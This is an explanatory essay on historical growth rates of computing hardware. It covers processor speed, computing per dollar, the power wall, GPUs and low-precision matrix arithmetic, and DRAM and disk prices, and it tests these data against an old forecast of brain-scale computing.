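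Gwennap had to combine several benchmarks because nobody had run the same one on all the chips. He used Dhrystone, a short artificial program, for the oldest chips and results from SPEC, a set of longer test programs, for the rest. *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (Shape of Code, 2026) recounts that SPEC first appeared in 1989 and changed in 1992 and 1995. Gwennap's method largely removed the effect of better compilers, the programs that translate code into a processor's instructions. McCallum's speeds for an 8088 PC and a 100 MHz Pentium differ by a factor of 428, about twice Gwennap's 200. Compilers could account for the whole difference, since Gwennap thought they added another 5 to 10% a year, and even 5% a year doubles speed in 15 years.

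### Two phases for leading processors

The best-known chart of processor speed, from John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, plots the speed of leading single processors relative to the VAX-11/780. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the chapter with the chart, gives growth rates of 25% a year until the mid-1980s and 52% a year after that, or factors of 9.3 and 66 per decade.

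Hennessy and Patterson attribute the first phase mostly to better chip manufacturing and the extra growth in the second to better processor design. An important example was RISC (reduced instruction set computing), which uses a small set of simple instructions that suit pipelining. Gwennap found that the leading RISC chips improved by about 55% a year from 1986, close to the textbook's rate. But he expected manufacturing alone to provide about 40% a year, through faster clocks and larger caches, which leaves less of the growth attributable to new designs.

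Leading processors sped up by 25% a year for eight years and then 52% a year for eleven, or about 600-fold in total. That is a factor of about 29 per decade between 1978 and 1997, compared with 118 for the desktop in the table above. The difference is mostly due to desktops catching up with the leading processors. A VAX was 43 times as fast as an Apple II and, at $500,000 in 1979, hundreds of times as expensive. By 1997 the leading single processors were only about twice as fast as a Pentium Pro. Desktops could close that gap only once, so part of their growth could not continue, no matter how much chip technology improved.

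Witham's tenfold rate is a good description of leading processors up to the mid-1980s. Over the next decade, they grew more than six times as fast.

### Computing per dollar

Nordhaus measured what a fixed amount of computing cost at different dates. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) summarises his first results, from 2001. Computing per dollar grew by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and by about 80% a year after 1980. Over a decade, the earlier rate multiplies computing per dollar by less than 14, and the later rate by about 360.

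A later version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), covers 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern PCs. To compare them, Nordhaus linked measures based on addition times, formulas for early computers and modern benchmarks. His inflation-adjusted costs include the purchase price, spread over the machine's life, and the expense of running it.

To check that errors had not built up along this chain, his colleague Ray Fair timed 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a 1.7 GHz Dell. Based on those times, the Dell was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as a person with pencil and paper, compared with 4.1 × 10^11 on Nordhaus's index. The close match supports the index for simple arithmetic, but the check did not cover prices.

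Nordhaus's 2007 paper gives logarithmic growth rates, where a rate r means that a quantity multiplies by e^r in a year and by e^(10r) in a decade. He found that the price of computing fell at a logarithmic rate of 74% a year from 1985 to 1995, so a dollar bought about 1,700 times as much computing in 1995 as in 1985. Treating 74% as ordinary annual growth would give a factor of only about 250.

Sandberg and Bostrom used McCallum's data to fit separate growth curves for MIPS and LINPACK FLOPS per 2007 dollar. Moravec (1998) drew a similar chart of 150 machines in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, showing how many MIPS $1,000 would buy from 1900 to 1997.

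| Source | Period | Published rate for computing per dollar | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1965–75 | 36% a year, logarithmic | 38 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1975–85 | 22% a year, logarithmic | 8.7 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1985–95 | 74% a year, logarithmic | 1,700 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS | All years | Tenfold every 5.6 years | 61 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOPS | All years | Tenfold every 7.7 years | 20 |
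| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS | Slowest 20-year periods | Tenfold every 8.7 years | 14 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, MIPS | Most recent 20-year periods | Tenfold every 3.5 years | 720 |
| Moravec, MIPS | 1940–80 | Millionfold in 40 years | 32 |
| Moravec, MIPS | 1990s | Thousandfold in 10 years | 1,000 |

Tenfold growth per decade roughly fits the slow stretch around 1980, but it is somewhat low for the years before that and far too low for the years just before Witham wrote. Sandberg and Bostrom's rates don't show this change because they are averages over the whole period since the 1940s. Their FLOPS figure is less certain than their MIPS figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years for a tenfold increase, compared with 5.3 to 5.9 years for MIPS.

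Nobody has fully explained the slow period. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that makers of cheap home computers used weaker processors to save money. Nordhaus could not establish its timing or cause.

These sources are not fully independent. AI Impacts notes that much of Nordhaus's early data came from Moravec. Nordhaus found some of it inaccurate and checked the figures against original documents. By 2007 he was also using McCallum's data, as Sandberg and Bostrom did. The acceleration in the 1980s is still well supported, because it also appears in Hennessy and Patterson's chart of processor speeds, which doesn't use prices.

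The exact size of the growth depends on the benchmark. Nordhaus compared his index with WorldBench, a test based on ordinary PC programs, for the years 1992 to 2002. Computing per dollar grew by a factor of about 490 per decade on his index and about 180 on WorldBench, both far more than a factor of ten.

Someone could have arrived at Witham's rate from official statistics. Nordhaus gives two figures, 19% and 23% a year, for the fall in the US government's price index for computers between 1969 and 2004. These imply growth by a factor of 6 to 10 per decade, while his own index grew by a factor of about 160 per decade over nearly the same period. The government had valued computers by their components and features instead of timing them on a task. Buyers were also paying for more than computing. In 2005, an $809 Dell PC contained a $218 processor, and the rest covered things like the hard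 drive, the software and the case.

### The price of a transistor

Moravec's early work used a different price, that of a single electronic switch. In his 1978 essay, he charted it from $100 for a transistor in 1951 to about a twentieth of a cent for one in a 1976 calculator. Counting gains in speed and reliability, he described the trend as a steady tenfold fall every five years, or 100-fold per decade. The two end prices alone give a fall of about 130-fold per decade.

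Prices fell faster when a cheaper part opened up a mass market. Moravec cited transistor radios in the early 1960s and pocket calculators in the 1970s. He thought prices could drop a hundredfold in five years during such periods, and he expected microprocessors to do the same for computing.

On Nordhaus's figures, computing per dollar grew more slowly than this between 1965 and 1985. Cheaper transistors reduce only part of a computer's cost, since the buyer also pays for the power supply, the disks and the assembly. Very fast growth after 1985 made up the difference. Multiplied together, Nordhaus's factors of 8.7 and 1,700 give average growth of about 120 times per decade over the twenty years to 1995, close to Moravec's transistor trend. A hundredfold per decade was a good average for that period, but growth was much slower in the first half and much faster in the second.

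### Cheaper computers at the same speed

The 1 MIPS plateau that Moravec recalled in AI research lasted until about 1990, although computing was getting cheaper all the time. The reason follows from a simple relation:

> change in a machine's speed = change in speed per dollar × change in the machine's price

If buyers spend less on each machine, the second factor can cancel the first. Three computers from McCallum's list, spaced ten years apart, show that this happens in some cases and not in others. The first is a later model of Moravec's PDP-10. Prices are not adjusted for inflation.

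| | PDP-10 (KL10), 1975 | AT&T 3B2/400, 1985 | Dell Pentium, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $900,000 | $20,845 | $2,699 |
| Speed (MIPS) | 1.47 | 1.04 | 140 |
| MIPS per $1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.05 | 52 |

Between 1975 and 1985, speed per dollar rose by a factor of 31, but the price of the machine fell by a factor of 43, so the 1985 computer was slightly slower than the 1975 one. Over the next ten years, speed per dollar rose about a thousandfold and the price fell by a factor of only 8, so the 1995 computer was 135 times as fast as the 1985 one. These figures compare three hand-picked machines, but Nordhaus's larger sample has the same pattern. On the VAX scale, his median computer ran at about 0.5 MIPS in the 1970s, 1 MIPS in the 1980s and 270 MIPS in the 1990s.

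Faster machines were on sale throughout the plateau. McCallum lists the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1978 at 86 MIPS and $8 million, nearly 60 times the speed of the KL10 for about nine times the price. Physicists and chemists used large scientific computers like this, but AI researchers mostly did not. In his 1978 essay, Moravec partly blamed his colleagues, who he said hoped that clever programming would make up for slow machines and feared that admitting how much computing they needed would make AI look impractical and cost them funding. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, argued that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field's problem was a lack of theory.

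The plateau was not perfectly flat. Moravec counted the KA-10, the PDP-10 model he used in the 1970s, as a 1 MIPS machine, but McCallum rates it at only 0.2 on the VAX scale. Moving from a KA-10 to a KL10 would have made a laboratory's computer about seven times as fast. Moravec also wrote that by 1974 speeds had not changed for 20 years. That is hard to reconcile with McCallum's rating of 0.006 MIPS for the 1956 IBM 704, which early AI researchers used. The evidence for a plateau is much better from the mid-1970s onwards.

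Falling prices gave each researcher more computing power. Many people shared a PDP-10 at once, and Moravec estimated that this left each of them with about a tenth of its power. A personal workstation of the same speed therefore gave a researcher roughly ten times as much computing as before. But it ran a single large program no faster than the PDP-10 could, and a robot that had to process images in real time needed more speed. By 1989 Sun was selling a 10 MIPS workstation for $8,995, and AI researchers' machines soon began to get faster.

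## How fast processors have grown since 1997

Witham based his growth rate for speed on clock rates, which had almost stopped rising by about 2005. At tenfold per decade, the 200 MHz of 1997 should have become 2 GHz in 2007 and 20 GHz in 2017. Desktop processors passed 2 GHz in 2001 but run at only about 5 GHz today. Since about 2005, computers have become faster mainly by doing more calculations at the same time, often at lower precision. Their speeds are therefore hard to compare with a 1997 workstation's, and the date when machines reached 10^15 operations a second depends heavily on which operations count.

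### Why clock rates stopped rising

Every time a transistor switches, it turns a little electrical energy into heat. The amount depends on its capacitance, which is the charge needed to change its voltage by a given amount, and on the square of the supply voltage. For a whole chip,

> heat per second = switches per cycle × capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that his method was to lower the voltage in proportion to the transistor's size. Halving a transistor's dimensions halves its capacitance, but four times as many transistors fit in the same area, so capacitance per area doubles. Power is proportional to capacitance, clock rate and the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts its square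 to a quarter, so the clock rate can double without producing more heat.

Manufacturers never followed this rule closely. They kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing ones. After that the voltage fell, but more slowly than the transistors shrank. Horowitz (2014) estimates that in the 1990s it fell only in proportion to the square root of transistor size, while clock rates rose with the square of the shrinkage. The table shows how each pattern affects the heat from a given area of chip.

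| Each time transistor dimensions halve | Dennard's rule | The 1990s | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 4 | ÷ 2 | No change |
| Clock rate | × 2 | × 4 | × 2 |
| Heat per area | No change | × 4 | × 4 |

Clock rates rose faster than transistor speeds because designers used longer pipelines, with less work in each stage. Intel's 386 of 1985 had a two-stage pipeline, and the last Pentium 4s had more than 30 stages. In *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012) estimate that faster transistors alone would have raised clock rates to only about 500 MHz by the time they wrote. Between the 386 and the Pentium 4, transistor dimensions shrank 16-fold, voltage fell fourfold and clock rates rose 200-fold. Those changes alone would have raised heat per unit area 200-fold (16 × 200 ÷ 4²), but it rose only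 about 32-fold because designers saved power in other ways, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip.

Then the voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold, but a small current leaks through even below it. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, because it depends on the thermal energy of the electrons, which does not shrink with the transistor. By Horowitz and colleagues' figures, lowering the threshold by 160 millivolts raises the leakage about a hundredfold. They cite research by Nose and Sakurai showing that the most efficient design loses about 30% as much power to leakage as it uses for switching, so lowering the threshold further would waste more power than it saved.

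Transistors switch slowly unless the supply voltage is well above the threshold, so once designers could not lower the threshold, they could lower the supply only by giving up speed. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltages had barely fallen since the generation of chips with 130-nanometre features, which went on sale around 2001. Dennard later described the same limit and a second one, which was that the insulating layer inside each transistor had become so thin that current was tunnelling through it.

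With the voltage fixed, halving the transistors' dimensions quadruples the heat per area, even if the clock rate rises only as fast as the transistors allow. Danowitz and colleagues say processors hit this "power wall" by roughly 2005. The National Academies also name power as the principal reason for the slowdown. Transistors kept getting smaller and somewhat faster, but designers could no longer use the improvement to raise the clock rate.

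### More cores and wider instructions

Chip designers used the extra transistors to add cores, each of which is a complete processor. After allowing for better manufacturing, Danowitz and colleagues found that a core's speed rose with its transistor count to the power of 0.37, so doubling the transistors made it only about 29% faster. Two cores can do twice the work of one. Two cores at half speed can also match one at full speed while using less power, because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage.

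Programs gain from this only if they divide into parts that can run at the same time. If a share s of the work has to run in sequence, then N cores speed up the program by

> speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

By Amdahl's law, if 1% of a program's work must run in sequence, 64 cores make it 39 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can make it more than 100 times as fast. Brain simulation divides well among cores because a program can update each neuron separately, although the neurons must then exchange signals.

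Designers also made each instruction handle more data. A vector instruction does the same calculation on many numbers at once, such as adding sixteen pairs. The next table compares the 200 MHz Pentium Pro desktop of 1997 with a typical high-end desktop processor of 2026. The modern figures are peaks for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

| | Pentium Pro, 1997 | Sixteen-core desktop chip, 2026 | Increase |
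|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 200 MHz | 5 GHz | 25 |
| Cores | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Operations per core per cycle | 1.6 | 64 | 40 |
| Operations a second | 3.2 × 10^8 | 5.1 × 10^12 | 16,000 |

That is a factor of about 28 per decade, and most of the clock's contribution came in the first eight years. Few programs come near the peak, because reaching it requires each core to fill every slot of its vector units in every cycle. If each core instead completes about four ordinary instructions per cycle, the modern chip runs 3.2 × 10^11 instructions a second. That is a thousand times the Pentium Pro's rate, or a factor of about 11 per decade. The comparison is rough because the Pentium Pro's speed is a benchmark score and the modern chip's is a raw count. Still, Witham's tenfold rate seems to have been about right for ordinary instructions on an ordinary processor, even though the clock rates he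 based it on stalled.

Single cores kept improving after 2005. Danowitz and colleagues found that each new design up to 2011 was faster than the last at the same clock rate and cache size. Some of the improvement came from better compilers, which raised the score on one program in the standard SPEC benchmark 18-fold on the same hardware. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between benchmark results from different years.

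### Graphics processors

A graphics processor, or GPU, was originally a chip for drawing images. Drawing repeats the same calculation for millions of points, so a GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units, while a CPU, a computer's main processor, has a few complicated cores. In the mid-2000s manufacturers made GPUs programmable enough for other work. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) compared more than 4,000 CPUs and GPUs and found that GPUs were consistently faster. They attribute the continuing gains to higher clock rates, larger chips and higher power limits, as well as to smaller transistors.

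In November 2010, NVIDIA released the GeForce GTX 580, a gaming graphics card. It could do 1.6 × 10^12 operations a second on 32-bit numbers, according to chip data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Witham had expected a PC to reach 10^12 operations a second in 2027.

Much of the GPU's advantage comes from using less energy to handle each instruction, which involves fetching it, decoding it and collecting its inputs. According to *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, this handling takes about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an ordinary CPU core, while the circuit that adds two 16-bit numbers uses 0.032. On a GPU, the handling takes about 30 picojoules, which is still twenty times the energy of a 16-bit multiply-and-add.

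### Matrix units and smaller numbers

A matrix unit spreads the energy used to handle an instruction over more arithmetic. One instruction multiplies two small grids of numbers and adds the results to a third grid. These operations make up most of the computation in an artificial neural network. By Dally's figures, handling adds only 22% to the energy of such an instruction. NVIDIA's first chip with matrix units, the V100 of 2017, did 1.6 × 10^13 operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 1.2 × 10^14 in its matrix units.

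Lower numerical precision helps because the size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules, compared with 0.2 for two 8-bit ones. Smaller numbers also take up less memory and move faster. Neural networks still work well with them, so designers moved from 32 bits to 16, then 8, and more recently 4.

NVIDIA added another technique, structured sparsity, in 2020. If a programmer sets two of every four numbers in a network to zero, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero. In its sparse figures, NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them.

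One chip can therefore have many speeds. The table lists speeds for NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022. The first three rows come from Epoch AI's data and the last two from Dally's.

| Arithmetic on an H100 | Operations a second | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 6.7 × 10^13 | |
| 16-bit, ordinary units | 1.3 × 10^14 | 2 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 9.9 × 10^14 | 7.6 |
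| 8-bit, matrix units | 2 × 10^15 | 2 |
| 8-bit, matrix units, counting sparsity | 4 × 10^15 | 2 |

The highest figure is 60 times the lowest, a bigger difference than most of the growth rates below produce in a decade.

Dally charted the fastest mode of each NVIDIA generation from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 × 10^12 operations a second, to the H100, at 4 × 10^15. He divided the thousandfold gain into factors of 16 for smaller number formats, 12.5 for complex instructions such as those for matrices, 2.5 for better manufacturing and 2 for sparsity. Merritt points out in *Heeding Huang's Law* that the factor of 2.5 covers the whole move from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre technology. In the 1980s and 1990s, smaller transistors had been a main source of extra speed.

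Epoch AI's data allow a different breakdown of the speedup. In plain 32-bit arithmetic, the K20X did 3.9 × 10^12 operations a second and the H100 was 17 times as fast. The remaining factor of 60 is the range in the table above. Dally's factor for manufacturing is much smaller than 17, presumably because chips also became larger, used more power and were better designed. For a program that needs 32-bit numbers and cannot use matrix units, 17 is the relevant figure for that decade.

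Even that growth has slowed at NVIDIA. Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, does 8 × 10^13 operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic, only a fifth more than the H100. In 16-bit matrix arithmetic it is two and a half times as fast as the H100. NVIDIA is evidently using the extra transistors for the arithmetic that AI companies pay for.

### Speed per chip and per dollar

Published growth rates for the period after 1997 range from about 4 to more than 50 per decade.

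| Source | What it measures | Published rate | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, about 2008–17 | Cheapest 32-bit GPU computing, at launch prices | Tenfold every 10–16 years | 4–10 |
| AI Impacts, 2011–17 | Cheapest GPU computing on a benchmark, at current prices | Tenfold every 12 years | 7 |
| Epoch AI, 2006–21 | 32-bit speed per dollar, 470 GPUs | Doubling every 2.46 years | 17 |
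| Epoch AI, 2006–21 | The same, best-value GPU each month | Doubling every 2.95 years | 10 |
| Epoch AI, 2006–21 | The same, GPUs used in AI research | Doubling every 2.07 years | 29 |
| Epoch AI, to 2025 | 16-bit speed per chip, ignoring price | 36% a year | 22 |
| Epoch AI, 2023–25 | Speed per dollar of AI chips bought | 49% a year | 54 |

The lowest estimates come from a 2017 AI Impacts study of the cheapest computing available. It found that computing per dollar had grown far more slowly than in the previous quarter-century, when it grew tenfold every four years, or about 320-fold per decade. The data were poor because performance figures came from inconsistent benchmarks or manufacturers' specifications, and many machines had no clear launch price. The researchers checked for mistakes when a result looked unbelievable, so they warned that the remaining mistakes would tend to be in results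 that seemed reasonable.

Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs found faster growth, partly because it followed the whole market. When it counted only the GPUs with the most computing per dollar each month, growth fell to tenfold per decade, the top of AI Impacts' range. Epoch AI suspects that the faster rate for GPUs in AI research came from laboratories moving to better GPUs over the years, which would raise the trend without any extra progress in the hardware.

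Growth estimates also vary with numerical precision. Epoch AI lists Bergal's 2019 estimates for the same kind of hardware, which put growth per decade at about fivefold for 32-bit arithmetic, tenfold for 16-bit, and 44-fold for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI found no significant difference between 32-bit and 16-bit growth in its own data, and objected that Bergal's method relied on about nine data points. The H100's figures leave little doubt that switching to lower precision raises speed, but how fast each format improved once it existed is disputed.

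The 36% rate comes from a dataset of more than 180 accelerators (GPUs and other chips that speed up one kind of work). It holds the number format fixed at 16 bits, so it excludes most of the gain from changing formats. It also doesn't account for price. Leading chips have become much more expensive, so their speed has grown faster than their speed per dollar. NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 is about 200 times as fast as its P100 of 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation.

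Only the 49% rate is based on what buyers spent. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold by the total paid for them in 2025 dollars. It measured performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half the size. The sample has 24 kinds of chip, and NVIDIA's dominate because buyers spent the most on them. Epoch AI valued Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies paid to make them, so those chips look cheaper than they would be to anyone else.

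Three years is a short period for estimating growth per decade. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or 22-fold to about 160-fold per decade. Growth was also very uneven. It was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Comparing the P100 with the GB300, released about nine years later, covers a longer period. The GB300 offers 37 times the performance per dollar, which is also around 50-fold per decade, though these are only two chips.

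Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49%. That growth rate is well above what AI Impacts found for the 2010s but far below the 1,700-fold per decade that Nordhaus measured for 1985 to 1995.

By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second. The brain-scale speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 16 bits each, is 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations a second, so chips that fast cost about $11,000, down from about $29,000 at the start of 2023. Neither price includes the rest of the computer.

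### The first machines at 10^15

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer could do 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, according to Bostrom. On 26 May 2008 IBM's Roadrunner sustained 1.026 × 10^15, becoming the first supercomputer to pass 10^15, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*. The top speed grew nearly 700-fold in ten and a half years, or about 500-fold per decade, and much of that growth came from building bigger machines.

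Roadrunner's speed was measured on the LINPACK equations in 64-bit arithmetic, a far stricter test than the one behind the figures that chip makers quote. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner* lists 12,240 Cell processors, a variant of the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3, and 6,120 ordinary dual-core processors, in 278 racks. The machine also had 98 terabytes of memory, within 2% of the brain-scale figure, so it closed the million-fold gap in both speed and memory at almost the same time.

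It cost $121 million, however, and the million-fold gap was for a workstation. Each Cell processor had a peak speed of about 10^11 operations a second, ten times what Witham's rate gives for a single workstation in 2008. The other factor of 10,000 came from using thousands of Cells together. Witham had considered the same shortcut with a thousand PCs, on a smaller scale and at a much lower price.

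One of the first programs run on Roadrunner was PetaVision, a model of part of the human visual system. It had more than a billion neurons and trillions of synapses, only a small fraction of the whole brain's. *Los Alamos Supercomputer Remains Fastest in World* (2008) reports that it ran at 1.144 × 10^15 operations a second and needed only 32-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic that is about 1.5 × 10^21 operations a second, or 1.5 million times the brain-scale figure.

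Single chips took longer to reach 10^15 operations a second. In November 2019 the start-up Groq announced what it called the first chip to do so, in a press release carried by AIwire, *Groq Announces Tensor Streaming Processor Architecture Capable of 1 PetaOp/s* (2019). The chip did only a quarter as many floating-point operations a second, so the 10^15 figure must refer to simpler arithmetic on whole numbers. NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 reached 1.25 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers, but only if the count includes operations the chip skips because they involve zeros.

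In Epoch AI's data, the first chip to reach 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit matrix arithmetic was the BR100, from the Chinese company Biren, in August 2022. NVIDIA's H100 fell just short a month later, at 9.9 × 10^14, which NVIDIA rounds up. AMD's MI300X reached 1.3 × 10^15 in December 2023. NVIDIA's B200 passed 10^15 in a 19-bit format in March 2024. No chip in the data, which run to October 2025, had reached 10^15 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The closest was the BR100, at 2.6 × 10^14.

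The date when desktop computers reached 10^15 operations a second depends on what counts as a desktop computer. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card for PCs released in September 2022, does 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, so a computer with four of them exceeds 10^15. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, went on sale in October 2025 with an advertised speed of 10^15. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes the speedup from sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is half that. If speed also halves with each doubling of the number of bits, as it does between 8 and 16 bits on the H100, the DGX Spark does about 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second at 16 bits.

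An ordinary desktop CPU was still far too slow in late 2026. The sixteen-core chip described earlier has a peak of 5 × 10^12, which is 200 times too slow. Some large server processors get much closer with 8-bit numbers, but they have matrix units inside their cores, which makes them partly accelerators.

### Whether these operations count

In 1997, an "operation" did not mean a 4-bit multiplication inside a matrix unit. Witham's workstation could run any program at roughly its rated speed. A matrix unit does only one kind of calculation, and it reaches its peak speed only when the program supplies large, regular grids of numbers without a pause. Even then, the processor is often idle while it waits for data.

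Witham specified 10^15 operations a second, "not necessarily floating point", so whole-number arithmetic qualifies. Brain models do not seem to need much precision. BrainScaleS uses 6 bits for a synapse's strength, and Carlsmith guesses 8 bits for the arithmetic.

This is convincing for synapse strengths but less so for quantities that build up gradually. An 8-bit whole number has 256 levels, and rounding removes any change smaller than half a level, however many times the simulation adds it. A neuron's voltage changes a little at each time step, and learning changes a synapse a little with each experience, so a model that stores its synapses in 8 bits may still need 16 or 32 for the running totals. PetaVision's 32 bits were enough, but nobody seems to have shown that it needed that many.

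When matrix units simulate a brain, wasted work is a more serious problem than precision. They multiply every number in a grid, including the zeros. If a simulation takes 1,000 steps a second and neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, only one neuron in 1,000 to 10,000 sends a signal in each step, so nearly all the multiplications are by zero. Structured sparsity does not help much, because it skips only half of them. A matrix unit running at 10^15 operations a second would do at most 10^12 useful synapse operations a second. Ordinary GPU units can skip the inactive neurons and process just the signals that arrive, so their slower speed is the better guide for a simulation that follows individual synapses.

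Moravec and Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match what the brain can do with any efficient program. The most successful programs so far are neural networks, which run well on matrix units, so the 16-bit matrix figures are a fair comparison for this purpose.

The last table gives the date for a single chip under each reading. The first two dates are when the crossing actually happened. The 2030 date comes from extending the MI300X's 32-bit speed of 1.6 × 10^14 at 36% a year, and may be too early if other makers follow NVIDIA in neglecting 32-bit arithmetic. The two CPU dates come from extending the growth since the Pentium Pro, at 28-fold and 11-fold per decade.

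| What counts as an operation | A single chip reaches 10^15 a second |
|---|---|
| Low-precision whole-number arithmetic | 2019 |
| 16-bit arithmetic in matrix units | 2022 |
| 32-bit arithmetic on a GPU's ordinary units | About 2030 |
| 32-bit arithmetic on a desktop CPU, with vector instructions | About 2042 |
| Ordinary instructions on a desktop CPU | About 2060 |

The strictest reading comes out within a few years of Witham's 2057. The loosest is 38 years earlier than his date.

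## How fast memory has grown since the 1970s

Witham arrived at 2017 as his date for memory by assuming that memory would grow a thousandfold per decade. His comparison used DRAM, a computer's fast working memory, which has never kept up that rate for a whole decade. DRAM capacity per dollar grew roughly a hundredfold per decade until the late 1990s and only about fivefold per decade after 2010, and its price rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. Hard disks did become about a thousand times cheaper in ten years around the turn of the century, so his date looks much better if storage counts as memory.

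### How DRAM stores a bit

Robert Dennard invented the DRAM cell at IBM in the 1960s, several years before his rule for shrinking transistors. The cell has a transistor and a capacitor. The capacitor is a pair of conducting surfaces with a thin insulator between them, and it holds a small electric charge. A full capacitor represents a 1 and an empty one a 0. The transistor is a switch that connects the capacitor to a wire shared with hundreds of other cells.

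To read a cell, the chip sets the wire to half the supply voltage and turns on the transistor. A full capacitor raises the wire's voltage slightly and an empty one lowers it, and an amplifier at the end of the wire detects the change. Reading disturbs the charge, so the amplifier writes the bit back. The charge also leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip rewrites every cell many times a second, whether or not a program is using it. The D in DRAM stands for "dynamic" and refers to this rewriting.

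With only two parts per bit, manufacturers could pack the cells very densely. If they halve the length and width of a cell, four times as many fit in the same area. From the 1970s to the mid-1990s they brought out chips with four times the capacity about every three years, partly by shrinking the cells and partly by making the chips larger. The standard chip went from 16 kilobits in 1976 to 64 megabits in the mid-1990s, which is six fourfold steps. Over ten years, one step every three years gives

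> 4^(10/3) ≈ 100

A hundredfold per decade was therefore the normal growth rate for DRAM when Witham wrote. Growing a thousandfold per decade would have required quadrupling every two years.

### Memory in 1977 and 1997

The Apple II of 1977 came with 4 kilobytes of memory in its cheapest version and could take up to 48 kilobytes. Twenty years later, a desktop PC typically had about 32 megabytes, and Witham gave his workstation 100 megabytes.

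| 1977 | 1997 | Increase in 20 years | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple II, 4 kilobytes | Desktop PC, 32 megabytes | 8,200 | 91 |
| Apple II, 4 kilobytes | Witham's workstation, 100 megabytes | 24,000 | 156 |
| Apple II, 48 kilobytes | Witham's workstation, 100 megabytes | 2,000 | 45 |

At Witham's rate, memory would have grown a million-fold between the two dates. The largest increase in these comparisons is only about one-fortieth of that.

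Memory prices fell at a similar pace. McCallum, who compiled the list of processor prices, kept another for memory that goes back to 1957. Ma and Patterson (2026) reprint it in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. In February 1977 a 16-kilobyte memory board cost $575, and in December 1997 a 32-megabyte module cost $69. The module held 2,000 times as much memory for an eighth of the price. Over that period, memory per dollar grew 107-fold per decade, or about 170-fold after adjusting for inflation.

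The price of memory fell very unevenly. In McCallum's list, the price per gigabyte nearly tripled between January 1987 and April 1989, then fell by more than three-quarters before the end of 1989. It changed little between early 1992 and early 1996, then fell from $29,875 in January 1996 to $2,156 in the month Witham sent his email.

Memory per dollar had therefore grown 14-fold in less than two years, while thousandfold growth per decade requires only fourfold in two years. The price collapse mostly made up for the four flat years before it, although anyone reading the advertisements in computer magazines at the time could have thought Witham's rate was cautious. From January 1992 to December 1997, growth was about 120-fold per decade, close to the long-run rate.

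### Disks around the turn of the century

Hard disks came much closer to Witham's assumption. Steege, who blogged for the disk maker Seagate, listed the price of a megabyte of disk space at five-year intervals from 1980 to 2005. Those prices give the growth in capacity per dollar over each ten-year period.

| Period | Price per megabyte | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–90 | $233 to $9 | 26 |
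| 1985–95 | $71 to $0.75 | 95 |
| 1990–2000 | $9 to $0.0118 | 760 |
| 1995–2005 | $0.75 to $0.0006 | 1,250 |

The hardware site bit-tech made a similar comparison around 2005 and found a 500-fold increase. It started from a 1995 price of about 21 cents per megabyte, less than a third of Steege's, which accounts for most of the difference. One cheap or expensive drive can change such a figure by a factor of two or three. Still, both figures for disks are well above DRAM's hundredfold increase in this period.

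Disks improved so quickly because manufacturers found better ways to read them. A disk stores each bit as a tiny magnetised region, and smaller regions produce weaker signals. In the early 1990s IBM introduced read heads whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, and in late 1997 it began selling disks with a much more sensitive version. For several years around then, the number of bits per square inch roughly doubled every year, a rate that would multiply it about a thousandfold in a decade.

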